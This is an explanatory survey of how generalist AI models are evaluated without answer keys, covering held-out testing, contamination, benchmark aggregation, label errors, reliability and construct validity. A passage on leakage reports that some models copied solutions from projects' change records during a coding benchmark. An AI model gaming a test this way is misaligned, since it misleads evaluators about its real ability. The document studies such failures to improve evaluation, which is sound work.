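# Assessing the abilities of generalist AI models when there is no answer key

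## How held-out testing works, and what generalist models change

Evaluating a machine learning model means estimating how well it will do on cases it has not seen before. For most of the field's history, evaluators had an answer key. Someone had collected examples, recorded the correct answer to each and set some aside, and evaluators measured the model's accuracy on those. This procedure works poorly for the models that most people now use. Generalist models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, attempt almost any task a user can describe, whether or not anyone trained them for it. They learned from much of the internet, and they often produce work, such as a legal memo, a research plan or a long program, that has no recorded correct answer. Evaluators have responded by using methods from educational testing and statistics, and by having one model grade another.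 Each of these methods replaces a part of the older procedure that no longer works, so this section describes the older procedure first.

### The train-test split

Suppose a postal service wants a program that reads handwritten digits. It collects 11,000 images of single digits, called items, and a clerk labels each one with the digit it shows. The label records the ground truth, the answer that will count as correct. The engineers shuffle the items, set aside 1,000 as a held-out test set, and fit a model to the other 10,000. They then run the finished model on the test set, and it gets 800 items right, or 80%.

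The 80% is a forecast of accuracy on next month's post, and it relies on the same reasoning as an opinion poll. The test items must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects any other and all the items come from the same source with the same frequencies. The engineers must also finalize the model before they look at the test set. Each test item is then a random draw from all the digits the model might face, and the chance of a correct answer on it equals the model's true accuracy over that population. The average over many such draws is an unbiased estimate of the true accuracy, which means that its errors would cancel out over repeated tests. Accuracy on the training items isn't guaranteed to be unbiased, because the engineers chose the model to fit them. A program that stored the 10,000 training images with their labels would score 100% on those images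 but could only guess at a new one.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as a problem of statistical estimation. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The test yields the empirical error of a model f, its average over the n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The evaluator wants the expected error, the average over the whole distribution:

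R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

A model's performance on held-out test data can stand in for its performance on new data if the test examples are independent of the model, if they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data, and if there are enough of them.

The number of items needed depends on the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy due to chance in which items are drawn. For answers marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. For the postal service's score of 80% on 1,000 items, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the postal service can report 80%, plus or minus about 2.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. With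 only 100 items, the interval widens to nearly 8 points either way. The formula also becomes unreliable for tests this small, so Bowyer and colleagues (2025) recommend other methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*.

Test questions often come in groups, which can make a score less certain than it appears. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error on DROP was three times as large as the simple formula gives. The choice of questions also affects comparisons between models. If two models each score around 80% on separate samples of 1,000 items, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could easily be luck. If both models answer the same items and are compared question by question, that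 threshold drops to about 2.5 points, assuming their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

### From punch cards to ImageNet

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace held-out testing to Bell Labs in 1959, where Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers onto punch cards. They used the data to analyse Woody Bledsoe's recognition method and reported that they could not reproduce its results. Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained on samples from 40 of the writers and tested on samples from the other 10, with an error rate of about 60%. This may have been the first train-test split. Others could then try the same split, and Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, reduced the error rate to 41.7%.

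The idea then went mostly unused until the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had grown wary of artificial intelligence projects that promised more than they delivered. From 1986 it funded speech recognition on the condition that teams be graded on shared data. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, and many researchers began to compare their algorithms on it. MNIST, a set of digit images released in 1998 with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, became the standard exercise. ImageNet was the most influential of these benchmarks, which are shared tests with public rankings. It tested how well models could sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its yearly competition ran from 2010 to 2017, and a deep neural network's victory in 2012 set off the deep learning boom. About 49,000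 paid online workers in 167 countries provided the labels.

All this success relied on reusing test sets, which statisticians had warned against. Textbooks told researchers to use a test set only once, but in practice thousands of teams tested on the same images, kept whatever raised the score and tested again. To see the danger, suppose many programs guess yes or no at random, and we keep those that beat 50% on the test set and take their majority vote. The vote will score well above 50% on that test set but no better than chance on new data. Hardt and Recht show that, in the worst case, the largest error in the scores of k models on n test items grows roughly as √(log k / n) if the models are chosen in advance, but can grow as √(k/n) if each is chosen in light of earlier scores. For 1,000 models and 10,000 test items, ignoring constants, these errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points.

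Two studies from 2019 checked whether anything like this had happened. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images from the same photo site and a similar period, using the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed. The former leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, and AlexNet, the 2012 winner, stayed 64th. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones. They should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old test set had inflated the scores, because they had benefited most from that tuning. The study could not rule out an inflation that was equal for all models, but the choice of images seemed a more likely cause. The researchers assembled three test sets from one pool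 of correctly labelled photographs. The sets differed in how readily human workers had picked each image as an example of its class, and average accuracy on them ranged from 12 points below the original score to 2 points above it.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, provided a cleaner experiment. It randomly splits each test set into a public part, which feeds a running leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winner. Both parts usually come from the same distribution, so a gap between their scores suggests overuse of the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries, and found that public and private scores agreed closely. Where the best entries showed signs of overuse, the effect was typically under one percentage point of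 accuracy. The exceptions were competitions with obvious defects, such as a public test set of 90 items. The study did not analyze changes in rank, because competitors with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance.

Reusing the test set did less harm than the theory allowed. But the absolute score was fragile because it depended on details of how people had picked the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be right.

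### Four conditions

The digit reader met four conditions that nobody had much reason to spell out. A generalist model strains or breaks every one.

- The test items are new to the model. A generalist model has trained on much of the internet, where many test sets also sit, and an outside evaluator can rarely inspect the training data to find out which.
- The task is known. A generalist model has no single task, because each user sets a new one.
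- The distribution is stable. The mix of requests shifts as people discover new uses for the model, so there is no fixed population from which to draw a sample.
- Every item has a label. Much of what a generalist model produces has many acceptable versions, or is so long or specialised that nobody has established whether it is right.

Keeping test data secret is a partial remedy for the first problem, contamination. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden data can keep contamination from inflating a model's score on the task in the dataset, but choosing which tasks to include is a separate and harder problem.

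Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains why adding more tasks to a test does not make it cover everything users might ask for. Users can combine tasks at will, and Burden's example is solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If requests vary along three dimensions with ten levels each, a test with one item per combination needs 1,000 items. With six dimensions it needs a million, so no evaluator covers all the combinations by sampling them evenly.

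In practice, evaluators pool many tasks into one benchmark and average the results. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the pooled tasks often look little like the work people give these models, so the scores are only tenuously linked to real use. Pooling also loses some of the stability that made ImageNet useful. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt compares a multi-task benchmark to an election in which each task casts a vote. Under some ways of combining the votes, adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest, a problem familiar from voting theory. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the 2019 finding that rankings hold even when scores do not also applies to these benchmarks.

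### Performance and ability

The digit reader was tested on the same task it was built for, so its test score predicted how well it would work in use. Evaluators of a generalist model nearly always want to know how it will do on tasks that were not in the test, so they need to distinguish performance from ability. Performance is the measured result, such as 80% on a particular set of items with particular wording and settings. Ability is a property of the model, inferred from its performance, that is meant to explain the score and predict success across a family of tasks. A later section gives the formal definitions.

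Burden's example of mazes shows the difference. Suppose a model solves every maze up to ten squares wide and fails on every larger one. It scores 80% on a test where 80% of the mazes are that small, and 30% on a test where 30% are. The model is the same in both cases, and "solves mazes up to ten squares wide" describes it correctly. That description also lets an evaluator predict the model's score on a new test, provided they know how large the mazes are. But writing such a description requires a theory of what makes an item hard, and "legal reasoning" and "scientific judgement" have no obvious counterpart to the width of a maze.

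The inference can fail in both directions. A model may have an ability and not show it, which is why [*placeholder*]

(Correction: the unfinished paragraph just above, with its stray placeholder, is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The paragraph below replaces it.)

The inference from performance to ability can fail in both directions. A model may have an ability and not show it, so *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) does not count a failed performance as proof that the competence is missing. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, at least partly because dogs cannot read. A model may also succeed without the ability, through luck or a shortcut. Psychometricians, who study mental tests statistically, call such failures slips and such successes guesses, and usually treat both as random noise. Jo and Wilson (2025),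 in the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, doubt that this works for AI models, whose errors often follow from the phrasing or formatting of a question. A model's consistent reaction to a benchmark's wording does not average out over a long test as random noise does, and the confidence interval will not reflect it.

### When labels exist, when they are few, and when there are none

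Reporting a model's performance and inferring an ability both require someone to establish which answers were right. A law firm testing a generalist model as an assistant, for example, would need someone to do this.

Multiple-choice questions from a bar exam come with labels, so the firm can compute an accuracy and a standard error exactly as the postal service did. Its remaining concerns are whether the questions were in the model's training data and whether they resemble the firm's work.

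A senior lawyer has time to mark perhaps 200 of 5,000 contract summaries. If 80% of those pass, the confidence interval is about 5.5 points either way, too wide to distinguish between two good models. The firm could have another model grade all 5,000, but those grades would be proxy scores, which stand in for ground truth and have errors of their own. The firm would then need to know how far the lawyer's 200 marks can correct those errors.

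No labels exist for advice on a point of law that no court has decided. The firm can check whether several models agree or whether one model contradicts itself when the question is reworded, or, if a case is pending, it can wait for the ruling. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt expects this difficulty to spread because models are becoming more capable than the people who would otherwise grade them.

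## Checking whether a held-out score can still be trusted

Suppose the law firm gives a model 1,000 bar-exam questions and it answers 900 correctly. The standard error formula gives an accuracy of 90%, plus or minus about 1.9 points. That interval doesn't account for the model having already seen the questions or for errors in the answer key, and a longer test would not fix either problem. The firm should check for contamination first, because a contaminated score may be meaningless. It can then ask how the developer prepared the model, how the test combines different tasks, whether the answer key is right, and whether the model would give the same answers tomorrow.

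### Contamination and leakage

A model trained on a test question and its answer may recall the answer without working it out, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new questions. This is called contamination. It is one form of leakage, which is any route by which a model gets information it should not have during a test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, draw on more than a decade of contests at Kaggle, where they worked, to show how easily leaks occur. In one contest, teams had to find artificial alien signals that the organisers had added to radio telescope recordings. The organisers matched the average and spread of the signals to the background, but their code computed the signals at a lower numerical precision, and this tiny difference was enough to tell the signals from the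 background. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams found a research paper with summary statistics and a graph of the test data.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, provides an example of contamination in generalist models. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or request in an open-source Python project. The model sees the task description and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. The original fixes are public, and many AI developers train models on the same projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might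 have added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the fix with its line numbers.

Questioning of this kind can show that a model saw a task, but not how many points the exposure added, and a model that recalls nothing may still have trained on the task. Comparing a model's scores on public and private items gives a better estimate of the points added. Half of the FACTS Grounding test set is public and the rest is private, so a model that does clearly better on the public half has probably trained on it. Scale Labs keeps a private set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, for the same purpose. The comparison works only if the public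 and private items are equally hard, which is easiest to ensure by splitting one pool at random.

Leakage can also happen during the test if the model has tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Filtering the training data would not have prevented this. The evaluator has to remove such records from the test environment and review what the models did during the test.

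Sculley and colleagues propose that evaluators treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. Sending is harder to avoid than sharing, because most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so even a secret test has to be sent to the company whose model it assesses. Many developers let customers switch off the storage of prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that the setting works and that every colleague used it. Sculley and colleagues accept that their rule makes results less reproducible, since any test that others can rerun counts as leaked.

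The rule is surely too pessimistic about what has happened to each test, but the law firm can easily follow it as a precaution. The firm can write new questions from its own unpublished files, give them to all the candidate models in the same week and retire them afterwards. A public benchmark can approximate this by replacing its questions regularly, as LiveBench does with material from recent news and research papers. But recent material is still online, and when the questions change, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier.

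### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's score without training it on any test items. For a multiple-choice test, the developer can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the training dataset that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They do not consider it cheating and doubt that anyone could prevent it, but it distorts comparisons because the model with the higher score may simply have been trained more on that kind of task.

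To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models, meaning models without the later training that turns them into assistants. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Since a model usually improves with the amount of computation spent on its training, they compared older and newer models at equal computation by fitting this equation:

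A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is training computation, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold cₑ, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same practice material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and afterward θ was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

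Further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had already practised. When the researchers fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models gained a similar lead over the rest, which disappeared once the rest had the same training. The researchers also tested two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which usually don't list the answer options. Instead, the evaluator checks which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they gained one when the same questions were presented as lettered multiple choice. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, so they don't explain the difference. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished, so much of it came from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

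The same work bears on "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. On MMLU, the older models scored near chance until their training computation reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After they were trained on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation among models, up from 63%. So smaller models could do the task after modest extra training, and the jump looked abrupt partly because the models had been tested without it. The finding covers two main benchmarks and models that are now old, so it doesn't rule out abrupt gains elsewhere.

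Equal preparation also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal preparation makes rankings agree more across benchmarks. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

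To apply the correction, the evaluator must be able to fine-tune each model and must have enough practice material. Zhang and colleagues used models of at most 14 billion parameters and benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, nearly all of them with fixed answer options. An outside evaluator often can't fine-tune a leading commercial model in the same way, and nobody has thousands of reference answers for an unusual kind of legal memo.

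Equal preparation also changes what the test measures, from how good each model is now to how good it could become with training. A buyer that plans to adapt a model needs to know this. But a law firm that will use the model as it comes has no reason to remove the benefit of the developer's practice, provided the practice carries over to the firm's work. The firm can check this easily by asking the bar-exam questions again without the lettered options. If one model's lead disappears, the firm should not expect to see that lead in contract summaries.

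### Averaging benchmarks is a kind of voting

The postal service's sample contained each digit about as often as the mail did, so the average gave each digit the right weight without anyone having to choose the weights. For generalist models, benchmark designers have to choose which tasks to include and how to combine the results, and their choices can determine which model ranks first.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examines in detail Hardt's comparison of benchmarks to elections. Many benchmarks combine the model rankings from each task into a win rate, which is how often a model beats another across all opponents and tasks. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models, A, B and C, and nine tasks, then add a fourth model, D.

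| Tasks | Order without D | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5 to 7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Without D, models A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. B gains more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

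The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. Suppose a rule can combine any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and never lets a single voter always decide the outcome. Then the overall order of two candidates must sometimes depend on how voters rank a third.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a real case of an added model reordering the others in HELM, a benchmark suite that reports speed and answer length as well as accuracy. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average place on those three measures, then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude-3-Opus down a place on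 speed without affecting GPT-3.5's place. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Zhang and Hardt searched for the set of lower-ranked models that, when added, would most change the order of the top fifth. In more than half of 11 benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking.

Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, since a new model doesn't change anyone else's average. But it gives more influence to tasks with widely spread scores. Suppose model A scores 90% and 50% on two yes-or-no tasks, and model B scores 80% and 58%. A leads on average, 70% to 69%. If someone replaces half the labels in the first task with coin flips, A's expected score there falls to 70% and B's to 65%. A is still better at that task, but B now leads overall, by 61.5% to 60%. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive noise of this kind in seven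 benchmarks that use averages. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more noise could change the final ranking. A benchmark can have a stable ranking if all its tasks rank the models alike, but then it measures little more than a single task would.

Some sets of results don't have this problem. Gordienko and colleagues show that comparing models two at a time by majority vote gives a consistent ranking if the results are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be lined up so that each measure is highest at one point in the line and falls off on either side. Adding a model then can't reverse the order of two others. The condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they checked, or about 41%, so an evaluator can test for it but shouldn't assume it holds.

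The law firm can count how often its lawyers ask for each kind of work and weight the scores accordingly. Designers of general benchmarks don't have one set of users to count, so they should at least publish the separate scores and show whether other reasonable weights would change which model ranks first.

### Saturation and wrong labels

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that leading models exceeded 90% on MMLU by January 2026, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. In response, the paper introduces a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which models at first scored poorly. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Scores on coding tests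 have risen even faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Errors in the answer key matter most when models score close to 100%. If a test of 1,000 items has 20 wrong labels, a model that answers every item correctly will score 98%. A second model that scores 97% has 30 recorded mistakes, but if it gave the true answer to the 20 mislabelled items, only 10 of those are real mistakes. Comparing the scores suggests that the first model makes a third fewer mistakes than the second, even though it makes none.

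Harder questions leave more room for scores to rise, but fewer people can check the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and later launched a regularly updated version, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

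Coding tasks are graded by hidden tests instead of a written answer key, and those tests can also be wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description, such as the name of a function, and therefore rejected working programs. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score around 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

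OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, but retracted the recommendation after a later audit. Software agents under human supervision found that 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and human engineers counted 249. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that incomplete work could pass. By the engineers' count, a model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must also have passed some tasks with unfair or misleading requirements. It may have guessed the missing details, remembered them or found them in the project's records.

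Evaluators can find many bad labels by looking at the items that strong models miss, especially if several models give the same "wrong" answer. But an audit limited to those items will correct only the errors that lower scores. Lenient tests accept wrong answers, so evaluators should also check a random sample of the items that models passed. AI has made such checks much cheaper, as OpenAI's use of agents shows. However, the engineers flagged lenient tests more than twice as often as the agents did, which is a reason to keep people involved.

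### Reliability over repeated tries

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. A model with 97% accuracy might always fail the same 3% of questions, or might fail any question 3% of the time. A single run can't show which is true, and even the score may change from run to run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested AI agents on finding the root causes of failures and ran each of them three times. With a weaker model, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while a rival scored between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead. The agents solved between 32% and 36% of the cases in some runs but not all. A stronger model did better mostly because it was more consistent. The share of cases solved in only some runs fell to 7% or 8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points.

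*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents a benchmark built to measure this. It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. Each family started from a prompt that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that it needed no expertise and that failing it would look absurd.

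The researchers tested 18 models on prompts grouped into families of four variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. Given four tries, they could solve every family. The strictest measure counts a family only if the model gets all four variants right on all four tries, or 16 correct answers. On that measure, the best five averaged 86%, ranging from about 81% to 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could solve in four tries and what it solved every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

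If a model failed at random on 3% of its answers, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than on text. An evaluator can therefore use repeated tries to find where a model is weak as well as how often it fails.

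The exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it uses only starting prompts that some model had failed. Which measure to use depends on the job. If a lawyer reads every contract summary, the firm mainly needs to know how accurate the model is on one try. If the summaries feed an automatic process that nobody watches, the firm needs to know how often the model gets every variant right every time. In either case, the firm should run each item several times and report the spread. Repeat runs don't count as extra items in the standard error, because they don't show how the model would handle different questions.

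### The case for competitions and rankings

Sculley and colleagues think objective scoring can still work despite these problems if a steady supply of competitions replaces fixed benchmarks. In a competition, many teams attempt a new task at the same time, so none can learn from another's published results. Some contests set tasks whose answers nobody knows yet. In CAFA 5, for example, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, a contest in fixing software bugs, freezes the entries for three months and then tests them on bugs that people reported in the meantime.

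This is the strongest available protection against contamination, and if the organisers run the entries on their own isolated computers, they don't have to trust a model's developer. But this excludes models whose developers won't hand over a copy. A contest also compares whole entries, including each team's engineering, so a win doesn't show that the underlying model is better. Using new tasks also leaves open how much each task should count. Kaggle's staff have an obvious interest in the proposal, but its main weakness is that a competition, by their own definition, needs an objective way to score the entries. They note that tests are easiest to design when checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Competitions will tend to favour such tasks, and much of a law firm's work isn't so easy to check.

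Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), makes a different defence in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt argues that rankings were always the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that absolute scores never transferred well from one dataset to another. Image classifiers kept their order even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could, except in size. If rankings are the goal, some of the faults above matter less. For example, random label errors on a single task lower every model's score and shrink the gaps between models, but they tend not to change the order.

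Hardt does not claim that this stability carries over to language models. Hardt's work with colleagues shows that rankings change when models are unequally prepared and when many tasks are pooled. Fine-tuning every model on the same material restores much of the agreement between benchmarks, but evaluators can't always do this. A ranking also doesn't show how often a model is wrong. The top-ranked model might misstate one contract in a hundred or one in five, and the firm needs to know the error rate to decide whether a lawyer must check each summary. AI companies have a similar need when they use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

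A ranking also requires a way to tell which of two outputs is better. Competitions and equal preparation don't provide one for a research plan or a novel legal argument. OpenAI points to GDPval, a test in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. This keeps the tasks out of the training data and allows for many good answers, but the reviewers have to be paid again for every new model.

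## Defining the ability to be measured

Suppose the law firm has dealt with all these faults. No model has seen the test questions, the answer key is right, and one model answers 90% of the questions correctly across repeated runs. The partners would like to conclude that this model is good at legal reasoning. That claim covers far more than the test questions, and nobody can check it until someone has decided what legal reasoning includes.

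### What the claim has to specify

An evaluator should decide which tasks the ability covers before writing any questions. "Summarises contracts" might mean English leases of under 20 pages or any agreement in any language, and a model can do well on the leases and badly on the rest. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average over all contracts or, if nobody will check the summaries, using the result for the type of contract the model handles worst. The evaluator should also write down which results would count against the claim that the model has the ability, because otherwise it is too easy to dismiss each failure as a bad question. Such results might include missing the termination date in more than 2% of leases, or a drop in accuracy when someone changes the names of the parties.

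Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, put the choice of tasks and the combining rule into mathematical form. A task t consists of a distribution from which items come and a judge that turns the model's output into a result L, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of model f on that task is

μₜ(f) = E[L]

Let T be the family of all tasks that the claim covers. An ability, which Wu and colleagues call a capability, is then any function C(f) that depends only on how the model's results are distributed on the tasks in T. It could be the full list of expected errors, one for each task, or it could be the largest error on the list:

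C(f) = {μₜ(f) : t ∈ T}  or  C(f) = max μₜ(f) over t ∈ T

If a model misreads 2% of leases, 3% of employment contracts and 20% of loan agreements, a list of error rates by contract type includes all three figures, and the maximum is 20%. A simple average would be about 8%, which doesn't match the error rate for any of the three types.

Under this definition, an ability concerns every item the model could meet, so an evaluator can only infer it from a finite sample. The ability doesn't have to explain why the model performs well. An earlier survey, *AI Evaluation* (2014), used a stronger notion, closer to the maze example, in which an ability is what allows an individual to perform well. The difference matters when the evaluator wants to predict results on tasks outside the family. Past error rates on leases and loans can't be used to predict the error rate on patent licences unless there is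 some reason to think that the same skills are involved.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A confidence interval doesn't address construct validity, because a test can give consistent results without measuring the intended ability, just as a bathroom scale gives consistent readings that are no use as a measure of height.

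Suppose the firm buys a test called "legal reasoning", with 1,000 questions that each describe a short dispute and ask which side should win. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence about whether such a test measures the ability it is named after.

- Face validity is whether the test looks right. The firm's lawyers read the questions and agree that they look like legal reasoning.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of the ability. Here every question applies one settled rule to some facts, and none asks the model to reconcile two conflicting precedents.
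- Ecological validity is whether the test resembles the real setting. Each dispute takes up one paragraph, while a client's file may run to 300 pages.
- Predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance, such as the marks that senior lawyers give the model's memos next month.
- Convergent validity is whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability. The firm could use disputes under invented statutes, which no model can have memorised.
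- Discriminant validity is whether scores differ from those on tests of other abilities, such as a quiz on the names of famous cases.

Suppose the firm gives all three tests to 30 models. Scores on the "legal reasoning" test correlate at 0.9 with scores on the quiz on case names, but at only 0.4 with scores on the invented statutes. The test then mostly measures knowledge. The 0.9 alone would be weak evidence of this, because models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything. The low correlation with the invented statutes is stronger evidence, because two tests of the same ability should correlate highly.

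*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the score for it. Suppose model A can recall the relevant rule for 900 of the 1,000 questions and answers 720 correctly, while model B can recall the rule for 600 and answers 570 correctly. Assume that neither can answer without the rule. Model A scores 72% and model B scores 57%, but A correctly applies only 80% of the rules it recalls, while B applies 95%. If the firm plans to attach the relevant statutes to every request, B may be the better choice. However, B's rate could be higher because its 600 rules are easier to apply, so the firm should compare the models on questions where both can recall the rule, or rerun the test with the rule included in every question.

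Bean and colleagues also reviewed how often designers of language model benchmarks address such problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

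Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some or all of their items from conveniently available data, which can narrow a test in ways that its designers don't notice. For example, the AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a benchmark made of them doesn't test how well a model calculates with harder ones. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

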